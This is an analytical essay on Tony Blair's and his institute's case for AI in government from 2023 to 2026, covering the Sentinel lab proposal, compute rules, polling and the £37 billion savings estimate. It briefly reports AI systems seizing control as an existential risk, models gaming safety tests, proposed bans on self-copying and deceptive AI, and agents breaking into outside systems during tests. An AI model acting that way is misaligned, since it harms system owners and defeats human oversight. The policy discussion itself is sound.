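# Tony Blair's public case for AI, 2023 to 2025

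## Blair's argument that governments must reorganise around AI

Tony Blair led the British Labour Party to three election victories and was prime minister from 1997 to 2007. Since early 2023 he has argued, in reports, speeches and interviews, that artificial intelligence is the defining change of the era and that governments must adopt it quickly and rebuild the state around it. He wrote the main reports with William Hague, who led the Conservative Party against him from 1997 to 2001. Harvard Kennedy School (2023) carried an opinion piece recalling that many people last saw the two men together when they debated each week at prime minister's questions.

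Blair makes the case through the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a non-profit organisation that writes policy, advises governments and hosts a conference called Future of Britain. Blackman (2024), in *There is only one gamechanger*, passed on two outside descriptions of it: a "globe-straddling foundation" and a "McKinsey for world leaders", after the consulting firm. The main texts and appearances are these:

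- 22 February 2023: Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, set out a programme for science and technology as a whole.
- 13 June 2023: Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, applied the programme to AI in a second joint report with the same main title.
- 15 June 2023: Smith (2023), in *Tony Blair thinks AI will save Britain*, published an interview with Blair about the AI report.
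- 18 July 2023: Blair opened that year's Future of Britain conference.
- January 2024: Blair and Hague issued a third joint report, on biotechnology.
- 9 July 2024: Blair spoke at the next Future of Britain conference, days after Labour won a general election.
- June 2025: Blair took questions at the summer meeting of the World Economic Forum.
- 26 May 2026: Blair (2026), in *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future*, restated the case as a programme for a Labour government in trouble.

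Blair did not write all of this himself. The cover of the June 2023 report presents it as a joint report by Blair and Hague, but the two men signed only the one-page foreword. Four TBI authors, Benedict Macon-Cooney, James Phillips, Luke Stanley and Tom Westgarth, wrote the body with seven contributors. Staff also worked on the February report. One of them described the work in a forum post, *AI Policy Proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague*, and mentioned being three years out of university. Blair therefore put his signature to the proposals in the June foreword and endorsed the rest of that report by lending his name to the cover.

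### The argument

Blair and Hague start from the view that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that nearly every industry can use, so that its effects spread through the whole economy, as those of steam and electricity did. In the February report they wrote that AI could outdo the steam engine and electricity combined. They reasoned that the earlier revolutions mechanised physical labour, while this one automates thinking. Four months later Macon-Cooney and colleagues were more modest and put AI level with the internal combustion engine, electricity and the internet. In July 2024 Blair said that the impact could be at least as big as that of the Industrial Revolution, according to ITV News in *Tony Blair* (2024).

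Much of the evidence in the two reports concerns compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The February report said the compute behind the most capable models had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, doubling every five to six months. The June report projected this growth forward, calculating that twenty doublings in a decade would multiply compute by about a million, but added that the pace was unlikely to hold in full. These figures measure what goes into the models and provide little evidence of what an economy gets out of them. The June report conceded that economists were still unsure about the effect on output, and relied on early studies of single occupations. These found productivity gains of 14 per cent in call centres and 55 per cent for programmers using an AI coding assistant, though the second figure came from the company that sells the assistant.

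The next premise is that the "British state is unsustainable", as Blair told the 2023 conference in a speech that UnHerd (2023) covered. David Gauke, a former Conservative cabinet minister who was there, summarised the particulars in *Will Labour dare embrace Tony Blair's agenda?* (2023). The tax burden was the highest since the 1940s, and public spending was still rising, but services were getting worse. "Palliative" spending (pensions, disability benefits, the running costs of health and social care) was crowding out "productive" spending on transport, science and hospital buildings. A year later, in extracts published in the Tony Blair Institute's *AI means there has never been a better time to govern* (2024), Blair called this a "triple whammy of high taxes, heavy debt and poor outcomes", with an ageing population and rising long-term sickness still to come.

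Blair then argued by elimination. Taxes were already high, debt was heavy and services were poor, so a government could not raise taxes much further, borrow its way out, or cut services and expect to survive. It had to get far more out of each pound, and Blair saw AI as the one thing improving fast enough to allow that. In an article for *The Times* just after the 2024 election, which The Independent reported, he accepted that planning reform and a better trade deal with Europe would help growth, but wrote that "the only game-changer is the full embrace of the potential of technology", above all AI. At the conference three days later, he told the new government that conventional policies would not be enough even if ministers pursued them with vigour.

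TBI's own figures give some support to the word "only" in that claim. At the 2023 conference the institute proposed a package of conventional measures (planning reform, merging pension funds, readmitting workers from the European Union, aligning rules on goods with Europe) and expected it to add 1 per cent to GDP. In the policy paper that Blackman quoted in 2024, TBI cited the International Monetary Fund for the view that AI could add up to 1.5 percentage points to British growth every year for a decade. If both figures are roughly right, AI would add far more than the whole package. However, the second figure is a ceiling, and it depends on gains at the most advanced firms spreading to all the others. TBI also called the timing "highly uncertain" in that paper, while Blair said on stage that he had "absolutely no doubt" that this was an era of transformation. A transformation that arrives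 in the late 2030s would do little for a chancellor with a deficit in 2025, so the claim that AI rescues the public finances depends heavily on TBI's estimate of savings inside government. Critics have attacked that estimate, which is £40 billion a year within a decade.

Blair's argument ends with the claim that the state has to change before any of this can happen. Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought that the people who understood advanced AI worked mostly in private laboratories and "definitely not in the Whitehall system". Their best evidence was that official advisers had noticed neither the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, nor the language models themselves until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Recent AI strategies from the government, the University of Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, also made little or no mention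 of either language models or artificial general intelligence. Procurement habits made matters worse. Departments save money by signing long contracts and buying equipment outright. Macon-Cooney and colleagues called these savings "inflexibility discounts", which are a poor bargain when the technology may change several times before the contract ends.

Their second reason for rebuilding the state was that companies controlling advanced AI could become more powerful than the state, and that a government cannot regulate what it neither understands nor can predict. This reason is stronger because officials would need to be able to question the laboratories on equal terms even if AI saved the government nothing. To find the expertise, they wanted more advice from "leading global tech companies" and year-long exchanges of staff between industry and government. The exchanges would follow a code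 of conduct against regulatory capture (the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees), but they insisted that the code must not be onerous. This reliance on the companies sits awkwardly with their warning, a few pages later, that competition among the same companies makes safety a lower priority.

### What the 2023 reports proposed

The February report called the goal a "strategic state", meaning a government reorganised around science and technology. Blair and Hague expected it to be "smaller in scope but more effective in its delivery". It would have a new centre of government backed by the prime minister's full authority, AI systems developed by the state for public services, a single health-data infrastructure, a digital ID, and an agency to find and buy new technology for the public sector. Their model was the Covid vaccine effort, in which ministers and companies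 had worked quickly towards one clear purpose.

The June report was more specific. In the foreword, Blair and Hague called for ten times the increase in compute that the government was planning. They wanted an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, within a year instead of by 2026. They also wanted ministers to review major spending commitments and move the money to science and technology. Staff gave the reasons in the chapters. Britain had 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. On existing plans, the British state would own in 2026 roughly the compute that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-4 in 2022. They estimated government spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the public research budget, and thought the country needed to spend on the scale of HS2,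 its high-speed railway, to be a serious player.

The plans for reorganising government come from the staff text. Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed a joint science and technology team between the prime minister's office and the science department, with AI as its first job. They also proposed abolishing the AI Council, the government's panel of advisers, and winding down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work to make room for Sentinel, a national laboratory for testing advanced AI.

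Their most detailed plan concerned the Foundation Model Taskforce, a unit that ministers had set up that spring with £100 million, less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget. They argued that its head should report directly to the prime minister, hire a fresh team and be exempt from the Treasury's usual business-case tests, because nobody can state in advance what research will find. They also recognised the limits of the comparison with the vaccine taskforce, which had known exactly what to buy and could mostly ignore the rest of Whitehall, whereas an AI taskforce would first have to define its problem and would then need the cooperation of nearly every department.

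In the headline for the interview with Blair that week, Smith added that Blair was "just not quite sure how it should work". That is a little unfair, because the document makes many recommendations, but it also states that nobody could yet lay out a definitive plan.

Some of the programme came about. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce and appeared at TBI's conference that July in conversation with Macon-Cooney. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The exascale computer did not arrive within a year, and Starmer's government shelved the project in August 2024 before reviving it in June 2025. None of this is good evidence of Blair's influence, because the government had planned both the taskforce and the supercomputer before the report appeared, and the report mostly asked for more of them, sooner.

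### The speeches and the Labour Party

In July 2023 Blair applied the argument to his own party. "Though the world is changing, the state is not," he said in a conference speech quoted at length in LBC's *Failing to master AI could see retreat of progressive politics* (2023). He said that mastering the industrial revolution had become the mission of the Liberal Party in the nineteenth century and then of Labour, and that the progressive mission now was to master the technological revolution. He warned that a party that failed would "retreat", either into old-fashioned state intervention with a dislike of globalisation or into identity politics, which he thought risked mirroring the divisiveness of the far right.

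The historical parallel supports Blair's case less than he suggested. Liberal and Labour governments shaped industrial society largely through factory laws, social insurance and trade-union rights, which limited and softened industry's effects on people. They put little effort into urging faster adoption of steam engines. A Labour politician could fully accept the parallel and conclude from it that AI needs more regulation.

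Gauke noticed a different difficulty that nobody at the conference raised openly. If AI is to save the taxpayer a great deal, the public sector must end up employing fewer people, so teachers are right to fear for their jobs. The programme also needs tight control of spending in the meantime, reforms that the trade unions will fight, and a larger role for private companies in public services. Each of these is close to taboo in the Labour Party. Gauke found Blair's analysis persuasive but doubted that Labour could act on it.

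Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, closed the same conference with a speech that suggested the doubt was reasonable. He attacked the "stand-aside state" and called for a new growth model, as LabourList reported in *Starmer backs redistribution but warns party must be "tougher" to win power* (2023). He and Blair could agree about technology and still want different kinds of government. Gauke observed that when Starmer spoke of partnership with business, he largely meant a bigger role for the state in the economy, whereas Blair wanted a bigger role for business in public services.

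A year later Starmer was prime minister, and TBI held its next conference, "Governing in the Age of AI", on the fifth day of his government. One sceptical newsletter, *I'm looking for a man in AI* (2024), called the timing "certainly a flex". The speakers included the new health secretary, Wes Streeting, and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis. Blair described the new government's inheritance as dire but was cheerful about it. He said there had never been "a better time to govern", because technology could now do in a few years what would once have taken decades. *AI means there has never been a better time to govern* (Villegas, 2024) quotes him as saying of the potential gains that "nothing else comes close". He also claimed that technology dissolved the "unproductive, binary choice between state and market". Gauke's list from the year before suggests that it does not, because somebody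 still has to decide whether a hospital's new diagnostic service is public or private, and who loses their job.

In 2023 the strategic state was meant to build supercomputers, a laboratory and its own AI models, among other things. By 2024 TBI's emphasis had moved to a "reimagined state" that would chiefly use AI, throughout its services, and save money by doing so. This was an easier case to make to a government with no cash, but it was also more open to challenge, because other people can check a forecast of savings.

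Blair's appearance at the World Economic Forum in June 2025 began with geopolitics, the other half of his outlook. Børge Brende, then the forum's president, asked whether the geopolitical situation could be any more complicated, and Blair replied that his institute would be "kind of out of business" if it were not complicated. The following year he combined AI and geopolitics in a single argument.

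### The 2026 essay and Starmer's reply

By May 2026 Labour had done badly in local elections and Starmer's rivals were preparing to replace him. Blair responded with an essay of more than five thousand words. He wrote that Britain was not ready for two "epochal changes" already under way: the rise of China, and in time India, alongside the United States, and a technological revolution led by AI. He called the contest between Streeting and Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, "extraordinarily retro". He argued that Labour's only workable strategy was to become what he called the Radical Centre, which decides on the right policy first and then persuades people of it.

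The essay ends with a ten-point agenda. Blair called the ninth point, reorganising the whole of government around the technological revolution, the "most important of all". The tenth returned to the reimagined state, now with the long-term aim of lower taxes and spending. He wanted new technical specialists to run it, rather than retrained civil servants, and some ministers from outside Parliament. Blair's case for AI had become more partisan since 2023. The joint reports had presented AI as a cause for every party, but the essay includes it in a programme with welfare cuts, a preference for cheaper energy over net zero, more North Sea oil and gas, and a softening of Labour's new workers' rights. Blair cites AI as a reason for several of these policies.

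That bundling drew the objection that Blair treats politics as settled by technology. Tax Research UK, in *Blair is claiming TINA I am sure there is TIARA* (2026), a blog post published the day after the essay, called it "full-on TINA", after Margaret Thatcher's slogan "there is no alternative", and accused Blair of passing off an old neoliberal politics as "realism for the age of AI". Blair's own wording gave the charge some support. He wrote that it was pointless to debate whether the revolution was good or bad, because it was simply "the thing". He used nearly the same words in September 2026, warning that governments could not "protect themselves from AI by ignoring it", as Koopman (2026) reported in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*.

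The objection combines two claims. The first, that AI will arrive whatever Britain thinks of it, is plausible for a middle-sized country that leads in little of the research. The second, that Britain must therefore burn more gas and spend less on disability benefits, does not follow and needs its own argument. A government could believe everything Blair says about AI and still pay for the transition with higher taxes on wealth. Blair himself came partway towards this on 1 June, when he wrote in *The Future Demands a Radical Response* (2026) that the debate was about the "how" of spreading power, wealth and opportunity, which is where alternatives exist.

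Starmer replied two days after the essay with *Tony Blair might not like my plan, but he's wrong*, which was courteous but disagreed with most of the diagnosis. Blair had traced the rise of populism to Labour's move leftwards after 2007 and had not mentioned the financial crisis of 2008. Starmer thought populism's rise began with the crisis, because it exposed an economy that had stopped working for too many people and places. He also rejected the idea of one overriding task. Government "is not a to-do list", he wrote, and a prime minister has to weigh every urgent problem against the others at once. This was the deeper disagreement, although Starmer did not put it in those terms, because Blair's programme rests on there being only one game-changer.

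Starmer conceded nothing on AI. He wrote that Britain was "at the front of the pack", that money was flowing into data centres in Essex, Northumberland and Yorkshire, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said the country was on the cusp of becoming an AI superpower. Huang sells the chips used in data centres, so his view is weak evidence. More importantly, data centres show that companies want to build in Britain, but Blair's complaint was about ministries. Starmer wrote only one sentence on whether government had changed the way it works, saying without figures that AI was improving public services, particularly the NHS.

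## How Blair weighed AI's dangers against its benefits

The June 2023 report was more worried about safety than Blair's later reputation suggests. Macon-Cooney and colleagues sorted the dangers of AI into six kinds:

- Technical: biased systems, such as a hiring algorithm, and "misaligned" ones that pursue an outcome nobody intended. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist slurs.
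- Ethical: facial recognition that invades privacy, and the exploitation of people who supply training data.
- Social: disinformation and the erosion of trust.
- Economic: unemployment, concentrated market power and infringement of intellectual property.
- Security: people using AI to design nerve agents, or extracting private data from language models.
- Existential: badly aligned systems, smarter than humans, that pursue their objectives by seizing "ultimate control".

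They did not rank the six dangers or give probabilities for them. However, their main safety proposal was a laboratory that would focus on the most capable current models, and they introduced it by writing that the world was moving closer to "superintelligent machines".

Blair himself committed to less than the staff text proposed. In the foreword, he and Hague asked for a national laboratory, a UN framework on "urgent safeguards" and action against disinformation, which they called an immediate threat. The warning about machines seizing control and the more drastic proposals appear only in the staff text.

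### Sentinel

Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave the laboratory, which they provisionally called Sentinel, three objectives. It would develop ways to inspect, test and contain advanced AI systems. Some of the tests would have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them without making it any safer. It would also keep Britain and its partners close to the cutting edge, so that they had a trusted source of advice. Finally, it would fund kinds of AI that companies were neglecting because commercial pressure was pushing them towards large language models, especially algorithms whose workings people can interpret.

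As part of its advisory role, Sentinel might assess when "advanced super-intelligent capabilities" were likely to arrive within two years, and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities". Macon-Cooney and colleagues did not explain how. American companies did most of the frontier research, and a British laboratory could not order them to stop. The idea also seemed at odds with Macon-Cooney's statement at the launch that "we're racing against time" to build infrastructure and "superstar companies", as reported in The Independent's *UK should set up 'national lab' to become world leader in AI*.

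Sentinel was meant to become the "brain" of an international regulator within five years. Sentinel would loosely resemble CERN, the European particle-physics centre, and the regulator would work like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Companies might begin by voluntarily sharing their code and details of their models. If enough countries joined, the law could require the largest companies to take part and to complete Sentinel's evaluations before supplying powerful models to member governments.

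It never became clear how far the laboratory itself would regulate. Macon-Cooney and colleagues described it in one place as an adviser to regulators and in another as the future "international regulatory function". They also wanted a separate British AI regulator. *AI Policy Proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague* called the laboratory a "research laboratory and regulator".

Macon-Cooney and colleagues joined the two jobs because, they wrote in the report, "regulation is research; research is regulation". Engineers can calculate what load a bridge will bear before it is built, but no comparable theory predicts what a larger AI model will be able to do, and researchers keep finding new abilities in existing models. Legislators therefore cannot write the right test into law in advance. Someone has to find out which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them, and the rules have to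 change as the findings change. A company could misuse this argument to put off every rule until the research is finished, but Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that Britain could not delay starting to regulate.

They also set four "red lines", and expected the project to fail if the government crossed any of them. Sentinel needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, which they judged by DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year. They said it was better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter globally. Sentinel also needed the same freedom from bureaucracy as ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. It needed tight security, both to stop hostile actors stealing dangerous models and to contain the models themselves. Finally, it needed a technical expert in charge, "such as the leader of a frontier-industry lab". Choosing such a leader would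 put someone from the industry in charge of the body that tested it.

### Rules for compute, deepfakes and agents

Several of the other rules proposed alongside Sentinel concerned compute. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted laboratories to report any training run above a threshold, such as the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. Companies that sell very large amounts of compute would check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Researchers who wanted a larger share of the state's compute would have to accept more outside scrutiny and show that they would use it responsibly.

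The reporting rule had two weaknesses. Laboratories would be "required or encouraged" to report, so reporting might have been voluntary. The threshold would also become less useful if the report's own forecasts were right. Macon-Cooney and colleagues expected compute to become cheaper and algorithms to use it more efficiently. Many more developers could then soon afford a run the size of GPT-4's, and a dangerous model might eventually need less compute than the threshold.

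Their rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) were firmer. Companies would label what their tools produced and embed hidden signals in it to make it easier to detect. Social-media platforms would remove unlabelled fakes or pay fines, and political parties would stop using synthetic media in their campaigns.

Britain would seek a loose agreement on principles with every country, including China, and a promise from all nuclear powers to keep humans in control of their weapons. The proposed UN framework would cover only the most urgent matters, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI in research on the most dangerous pathogens.

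Macon-Cooney and colleagues also wanted the government to discuss international bans on some AI capabilities. Their candidates included AI that copies itself like a computer virus, strategic deception, the impersonation of real people without permission, and the use of AI to create biological weapons. They also listed agentic AI, which acts towards a goal by itself, and wrote that highly capable forms "may ultimately prove too dangerous" to develop. By 2026 such agents were in wide use. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. These incidents support the worry about agents, but they do not show that a ban would have worked.

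Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted Britain's general approach to regulation to fall between those of the European Union and the United States. The EU was writing one law for all uses of AI, graded by risk, which they thought would favour large firms and drive business away. The United States left rules to each sector's regulator, but spent so little on its own expertise that it might come to depend on the companies. Britain would have lighter rules than the EU and more technical expertise in government than the US. It would broadly follow American standards at first, let British firms volunteer for assessment against EU standards so that they could export, and perhaps set its own standards later.

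In their foreword to Macon-Cooney and colleagues' report, as published on the institute's website, Blair and Hague proposed working with the EU on a model "aligned with US standards". In the PDF edition, they wrote only of working with allies on a model that would attract talent and investment.

### Deploying first and investigating later

Blair admitted that he knew little about the practical side. Smith, interviewing him for the technology news site Sifted that week, asked how an AI mentor could be safe for children when language models produce false information. Blair was "not sure at this stage" and wanted policymakers and "changemakers" to talk in depth. Smith then asked how labels on deepfakes could work when anyone can run an open-source image generator or edit out a watermark. Blair did not know, but expected "strong sanctions" on people who broke the rules, although sanctions only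 work if the authorities can find those people, which was the difficulty Smith had raised.

Blair was more definite about bias. Smith pointed out that the government already used AI to help decide whom to investigate for welfare fraud, and that this often targeted marginalised groups unfairly. Blair accepted that bias was a risk but did not think it should stop the rollout. He argued that the "enormous benefits" obliged governments to go ahead, and that they should examine afterwards where the systems might be biased.

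The objection to this order of events is that it is unfair to the people it harms. Taxpayers and most claimants gain from a faster system, but people it wrongly flags may lose income long before anybody investigates. The June report had proposed a system with this weakness, in which software would estimate the probability that someone was eligible for a service and refer "edge cases" for review. If the software gave a wrong answer a high probability, the case would not count as an edge case, and nobody would review it.

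The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* (2025) says that poor testing and oversight of SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud, led to false accusations against about 26,000 people. The paper seems to merge two scandals, because that number usually refers to a separate affair over childcare benefits. In both cases, though, the correction came only after years of use.

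Blair's reply that the benefits are enormous is partly persuasive, because officials misjudge claimants too and a slow service harms the people waiting for it. TBI's staff developed the point in the 2025 paper, arguing that an AI system need not be free from error if it improves on "an imperfect status quo". If a system made decisions on benefit claims fairer and no less accurate, and cut the wait from eight weeks to three, refusing to use it would also hurt people.

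But a government can apply that test only if it measures the errors of both the old and new systems before the new one goes live. It also has to measure them separately for the groups most at risk, because errors can fall on average while rising for a minority. TBI's staff recommended published evaluations, a right of appeal and small pilots that included vulnerable people. This reverses the order Blair gave Smith, and it answers the objection better.

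### Blair on an AI crisis

In June 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Blair how governments would cope with an AI crisis comparable to July 1914, such as an escaped system or a bioweapon made with AI's help. Blair thought such a crisis was possible at some point. If it came now, he said, political leaders "wouldn't know where to begin".

Blair wanted developers to supply the facts and the options, as scientists and drug companies had during the Covid pandemic, and ministers to choose between them. Scientists could explain how a disease would spread, but ministers had to decide whether to lock down a country. He described AI policy as the same kind of choice. Some people wanted regulation because of the dangers, others feared that it would stifle innovation, and "balancing those two things, that's what politics is about". He showed his own leaning when he remarked that Europe was already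 moving in "quite an adverse regulatory way".

Patel asked Blair what would happen if the bodies responsible for AI were as broken as some health agencies had been in the pandemic, and whether he would sack everyone and start again. Blair repeated the distinction between expert knowledge and political decisions, but did not say how he would repair a failing agency.

He also did not explain how ministers would check what the developers told them. A company has a commercial interest in how dangerous the government believes its product to be. His institute had proposed Sentinel in 2023 to address this, and by the time of the interview Britain had an AI Safety Institute that did some of the same work, but Blair mentioned neither. His experience of Iraq gave him reason to see the problem. When Patel asked later in the interview how a leader can tell good intelligence from bad, Blair said the lesson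 of Iraq was that "you've got to go much deeper", which a prime minister cannot do if he or she depends on the developers for the facts.

In the second half of the interview Blair was more concerned about inertia. He said government systems have "always a bias towards caution" and should experiment more. A public service that does not innovate survives and gets worse, he argued, while a company would go out of business. He took the risks of AI seriously but favoured moving fast because he saw inaction as a danger too. Even so, he rejected Patel's suggestion that governments might privatise health and education as far as possible to get the gains from AI. He said the public expects government to protect its interests and would not let "these tech giants" run everything. He expected AI doctors and AI tutors in time, within a framework set by the state.

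### Whether safety faded from the case

Blair gave safety less prominence in 2024. In May he and Marc Warner, the head of the AI company Faculty, signed the foreword to Faculty's *Governing in the age of AI* (2024), a report on AI in government. They wrote that investing in AI was "for the most part" a "low-risk, high-reward" choice. They were referring to routine government work, so this does not contradict the warnings about superintelligence. They also wrote that governments should not be afraid to block systems that were not safe and explainable, which is stricter than what Blair had told Smith. But the foreword does not mention disinformation, weapons or loss of control.

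The Tony Blair Institute released long extracts from Blair's July 2024 conference speech, and they do not mention any danger from AI. Press officers choose extracts to make news, so the omission is better evidence of what the institute wanted to promote than of everything Blair thought.

Blair's staff kept working on safety. In September 2024, after consulting people from industry, universities and civil society, the Tony Blair Institute published a position paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set limits on acceptable risk and follow a set process if a model exceeded them. The institute wanted to build on these promises with binding duties for well-resourced developers. It thought that current models posed limited risks and did not yet justify restrictive rules,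 but that the government had to prepare for later models.

They also gave more attention to everyday harms. The government had allocated £400 million to the AI Safety Institute to the end of the decade, but only £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. Those regulators handle problems such as biased decisions and misuse of personal data, but many lacked the money, powers and expertise to do so.

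By July 2025 TBI had given up part of the 2023 ambition. Britain should lead in deploying AI rather than compete in training frontier models, according to a report summarised in MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* (2025). This change strengthens the case for something like Sentinel, because a country that runs its services on other people's models has more need to test them.

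### Public distrust

A poll that TBI commissioned from Ipsos in 2025 gave it a practical reason to care about safety. Ipsos' summary, *What the UK thinks about AI*, covers interviews with 3,727 British adults between 30 May and 4 June. Of these, 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy, 45 per cent as a risk to society and 59 per cent as a risk to national security. Only 20 per cent saw it as an economic opportunity. The most common barrier to using generative AI, chosen by 38 per cent, was a lack of trust in what it produces.

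The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) called public distrust of AI "a serious problem", mainly because it would slow adoption. The institute described scepticism about AI's capabilities as rational, given how often systems disappoint outside the laboratory, and recommended better testing, stronger regulators and training. Jakob Mökander, TBI's director of science and technology policy, said in the 2025 press release *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* that people needed proof that AI would "work for them, not happen to them".

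Some of the advice was closer to marketing. For each public project, TBI's staff wanted the government to publish a summary of how the service would run without AI, emphasising the higher costs and "poorer social outcomes". This assumes that AI improves the service, which the evaluations are supposed to establish. They also suggested celebrating British successes and gave Babylon Health as an example, although the digital health company had collapsed two years earlier.

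TBI's staff also hoped that more use would bring more trust. Among people in work, 56 per cent of those who had never used generative AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26 per cent of those who used it weekly at work. They admitted that the link could run the other way, since people who like AI are more likely to use it. They also cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that concern had grown since 2022 even as the tools spread. In the same research, more than 70 per cent said that stricter laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. TBI supported stronger rules sector by sector but opposed a single, all-encompassing AI bill, because it argued that issues such as copyright and public safety need separate treatment.

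### Sentinel and the AI Security Institute

Britain did set up a state body to test advanced AI, the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its founding mission was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, and most of its staff were technical experts, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*. Its role is close to the testing and advisory work TBI wanted Sentinel to do. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, and in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported.

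It has achieved this on far less money than Macon-Cooney and colleagues thought necessary. Spread evenly, £400 million over the rest of the decade is less than a tenth of their £1 billion a year. It also falls below the minimum budget at which they thought a laboratory was worth having. The Mythos access suggests that they set this minimum too high for testing, which costs much less than building models. However, Sentinel was also supposed to invent safer kinds of AI, which would have cost far more.

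The larger difference is in legal power. Sentinel was meant to grow into the core of an international regulator that large companies would have to join. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and by 2024 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) thought it should never become one, because companies would stop trusting it. TBI's staff wanted Parliament to make it an independent technical body. They cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become independent but never did, and lost effectiveness as a result. A few months before the government added "security" to the institute's name, they also warned against defining its role purely in terms of national security.

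The Labour government had planned a bill that would make companies' voluntary promises binding and give the institute more independence. In November 2025 Labour sources thought the bill might not appear until the next King's Speech, perhaps in May 2026, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). Without such a law, the institute can test a company's model before release only if the company agrees.

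## Whether AI would save a fifth of public workers' time

On the morning of the July 2024 conference, Blair told BBC radio that AI could save an estimated 20 per cent of the public-sector workforce's time. He thought it could automate 40 per cent of the tasks at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, according to *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* (Dunton, 2024). The 20 per cent figure comes from *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), which the Tony Blair Institute published that day. The DWP figure comes from separate work with an AI company.

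Confusingly, the workforce paper also has a 40 per cent figure. TBI estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public workers' tasks, which would save about a fifth of their time. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times (2024), took Blair to be claiming that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. It is much harder to show that AI saves time than that it can help with a task, and harder still to show that it saves money.

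### How TBI made the estimate

TBI started from O*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 900 occupations into work tasks, and analysed 19,281 of those tasks. TBI's staff thought having experts assess each task would make the analysis "intractable", so they used GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. The ideal evidence would have been timings of British officials working with and without AI, which TBI did not use.

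They described the procedure again in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* (2024), a November report on the private sector. It went roughly as follows:

1. Staff took about 200 tasks and wrote rules telling GPT-4 what to consider, such as the working environment and the ethics of automating the task. They revised the rules until its answers came close to their own assessments and to published studies.
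2. GPT-4 classified all the tasks by features that affect whether AI can do them. Staff added this stage because GPT-4 without guidance had "struggled with some assessments".
3. Staff fed the classifications back to GPT-4 with a provisional verdict on each task. GPT-4 then chose a type of tool, from free chatbots to robots, and estimated how much time it would save and whether it would be worth the cost.
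4. Staff weighted each task by its share of working time, which gave a figure for every occupation, and matched the American occupations to British workers through the Labour Force Survey.

The Tony Blair Institute defended the use of GPT-4 as "a form of the wisdom of the crowd". The model had been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so its answers might approximate what many informed people would say.

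### From a fifth of the time to £37 billion

The public sector employed nearly 6 million people in 2022–23 and paid them £240 billion. A fifth of that is £48 billion. TBI then set aside 2.3 million workers in understaffed professions, including doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers. It assumed that AI would reduce their unpaid overtime and improve their work, and that none of them would lose their jobs. This lowered the saving to about a sixth of the workforce's time, worth £41 billion a year if the government used AI "to its fullest possible extent". Subtracting running costs of about £4 billion a year leaves £37 billion.

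The exemption covers nearly two workers in five but removes only about £7 billion of the £48 billion in savings, leaving about £41 billion to come from the other 3.7 million workers. If the government cut a million posts, as TBI suggested it could, and spared the exempt professions, more than a quarter of the jobs outside them would go.

TBI put the benefit-cost ratio at 9:1. It seems to have divided the net saving by the running cost (37 ÷ 4 = 9.25), although a benefit-cost ratio normally divides the gross benefit by the cost, which would give about 10:1. TBI's ratio for the first five years, 1.8:1, fits the normal method. Costs of £4 billion a year come to £20 billion, and adding the net saving of £15 billion gives a gross benefit of £35 billion, or 1.75 times the cost. The 9:1 ratio therefore slightly understates the long-run case. More importantly, it describes a typical year after the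 government has finished paying for new data systems, training and redundancies. TBI expected costs to average £4 billion a year in this parliament and £7 billion in the next. Dunton reported that redundancy payments alone would come to about £24 billion for 1.15 million jobs lost over two decades.

TBI and Blair used several annual totals that week, and they are easy to confuse:

| Annual saving | What it counts | When |
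|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | AI in the public sector | End of this parliament |
| £12 billion | AI plus other reforms, such as digital ID and preventive health care | End of this parliament |
| £34–35 billion | AI in the public sector | End of the next parliament |
| £37 billion | AI in the public sector, fully in use | Long run |
| £40 billion | AI plus the other reforms | End of the next parliament |

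TBI had published a different £40 billion figure two months earlier, in its report with Faculty. Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) traces that figure to an official finding that AI could automate about a third of tasks. TBI and Faculty apparently took a third of a £176 billion staff bill, which is £58 billion, and subtracted development costs. This assumes that if AI can do a third of the tasks, the government can stop paying a third of the wages. The July paper at least distinguished the share of tasks AI could do from the share of time it could save.

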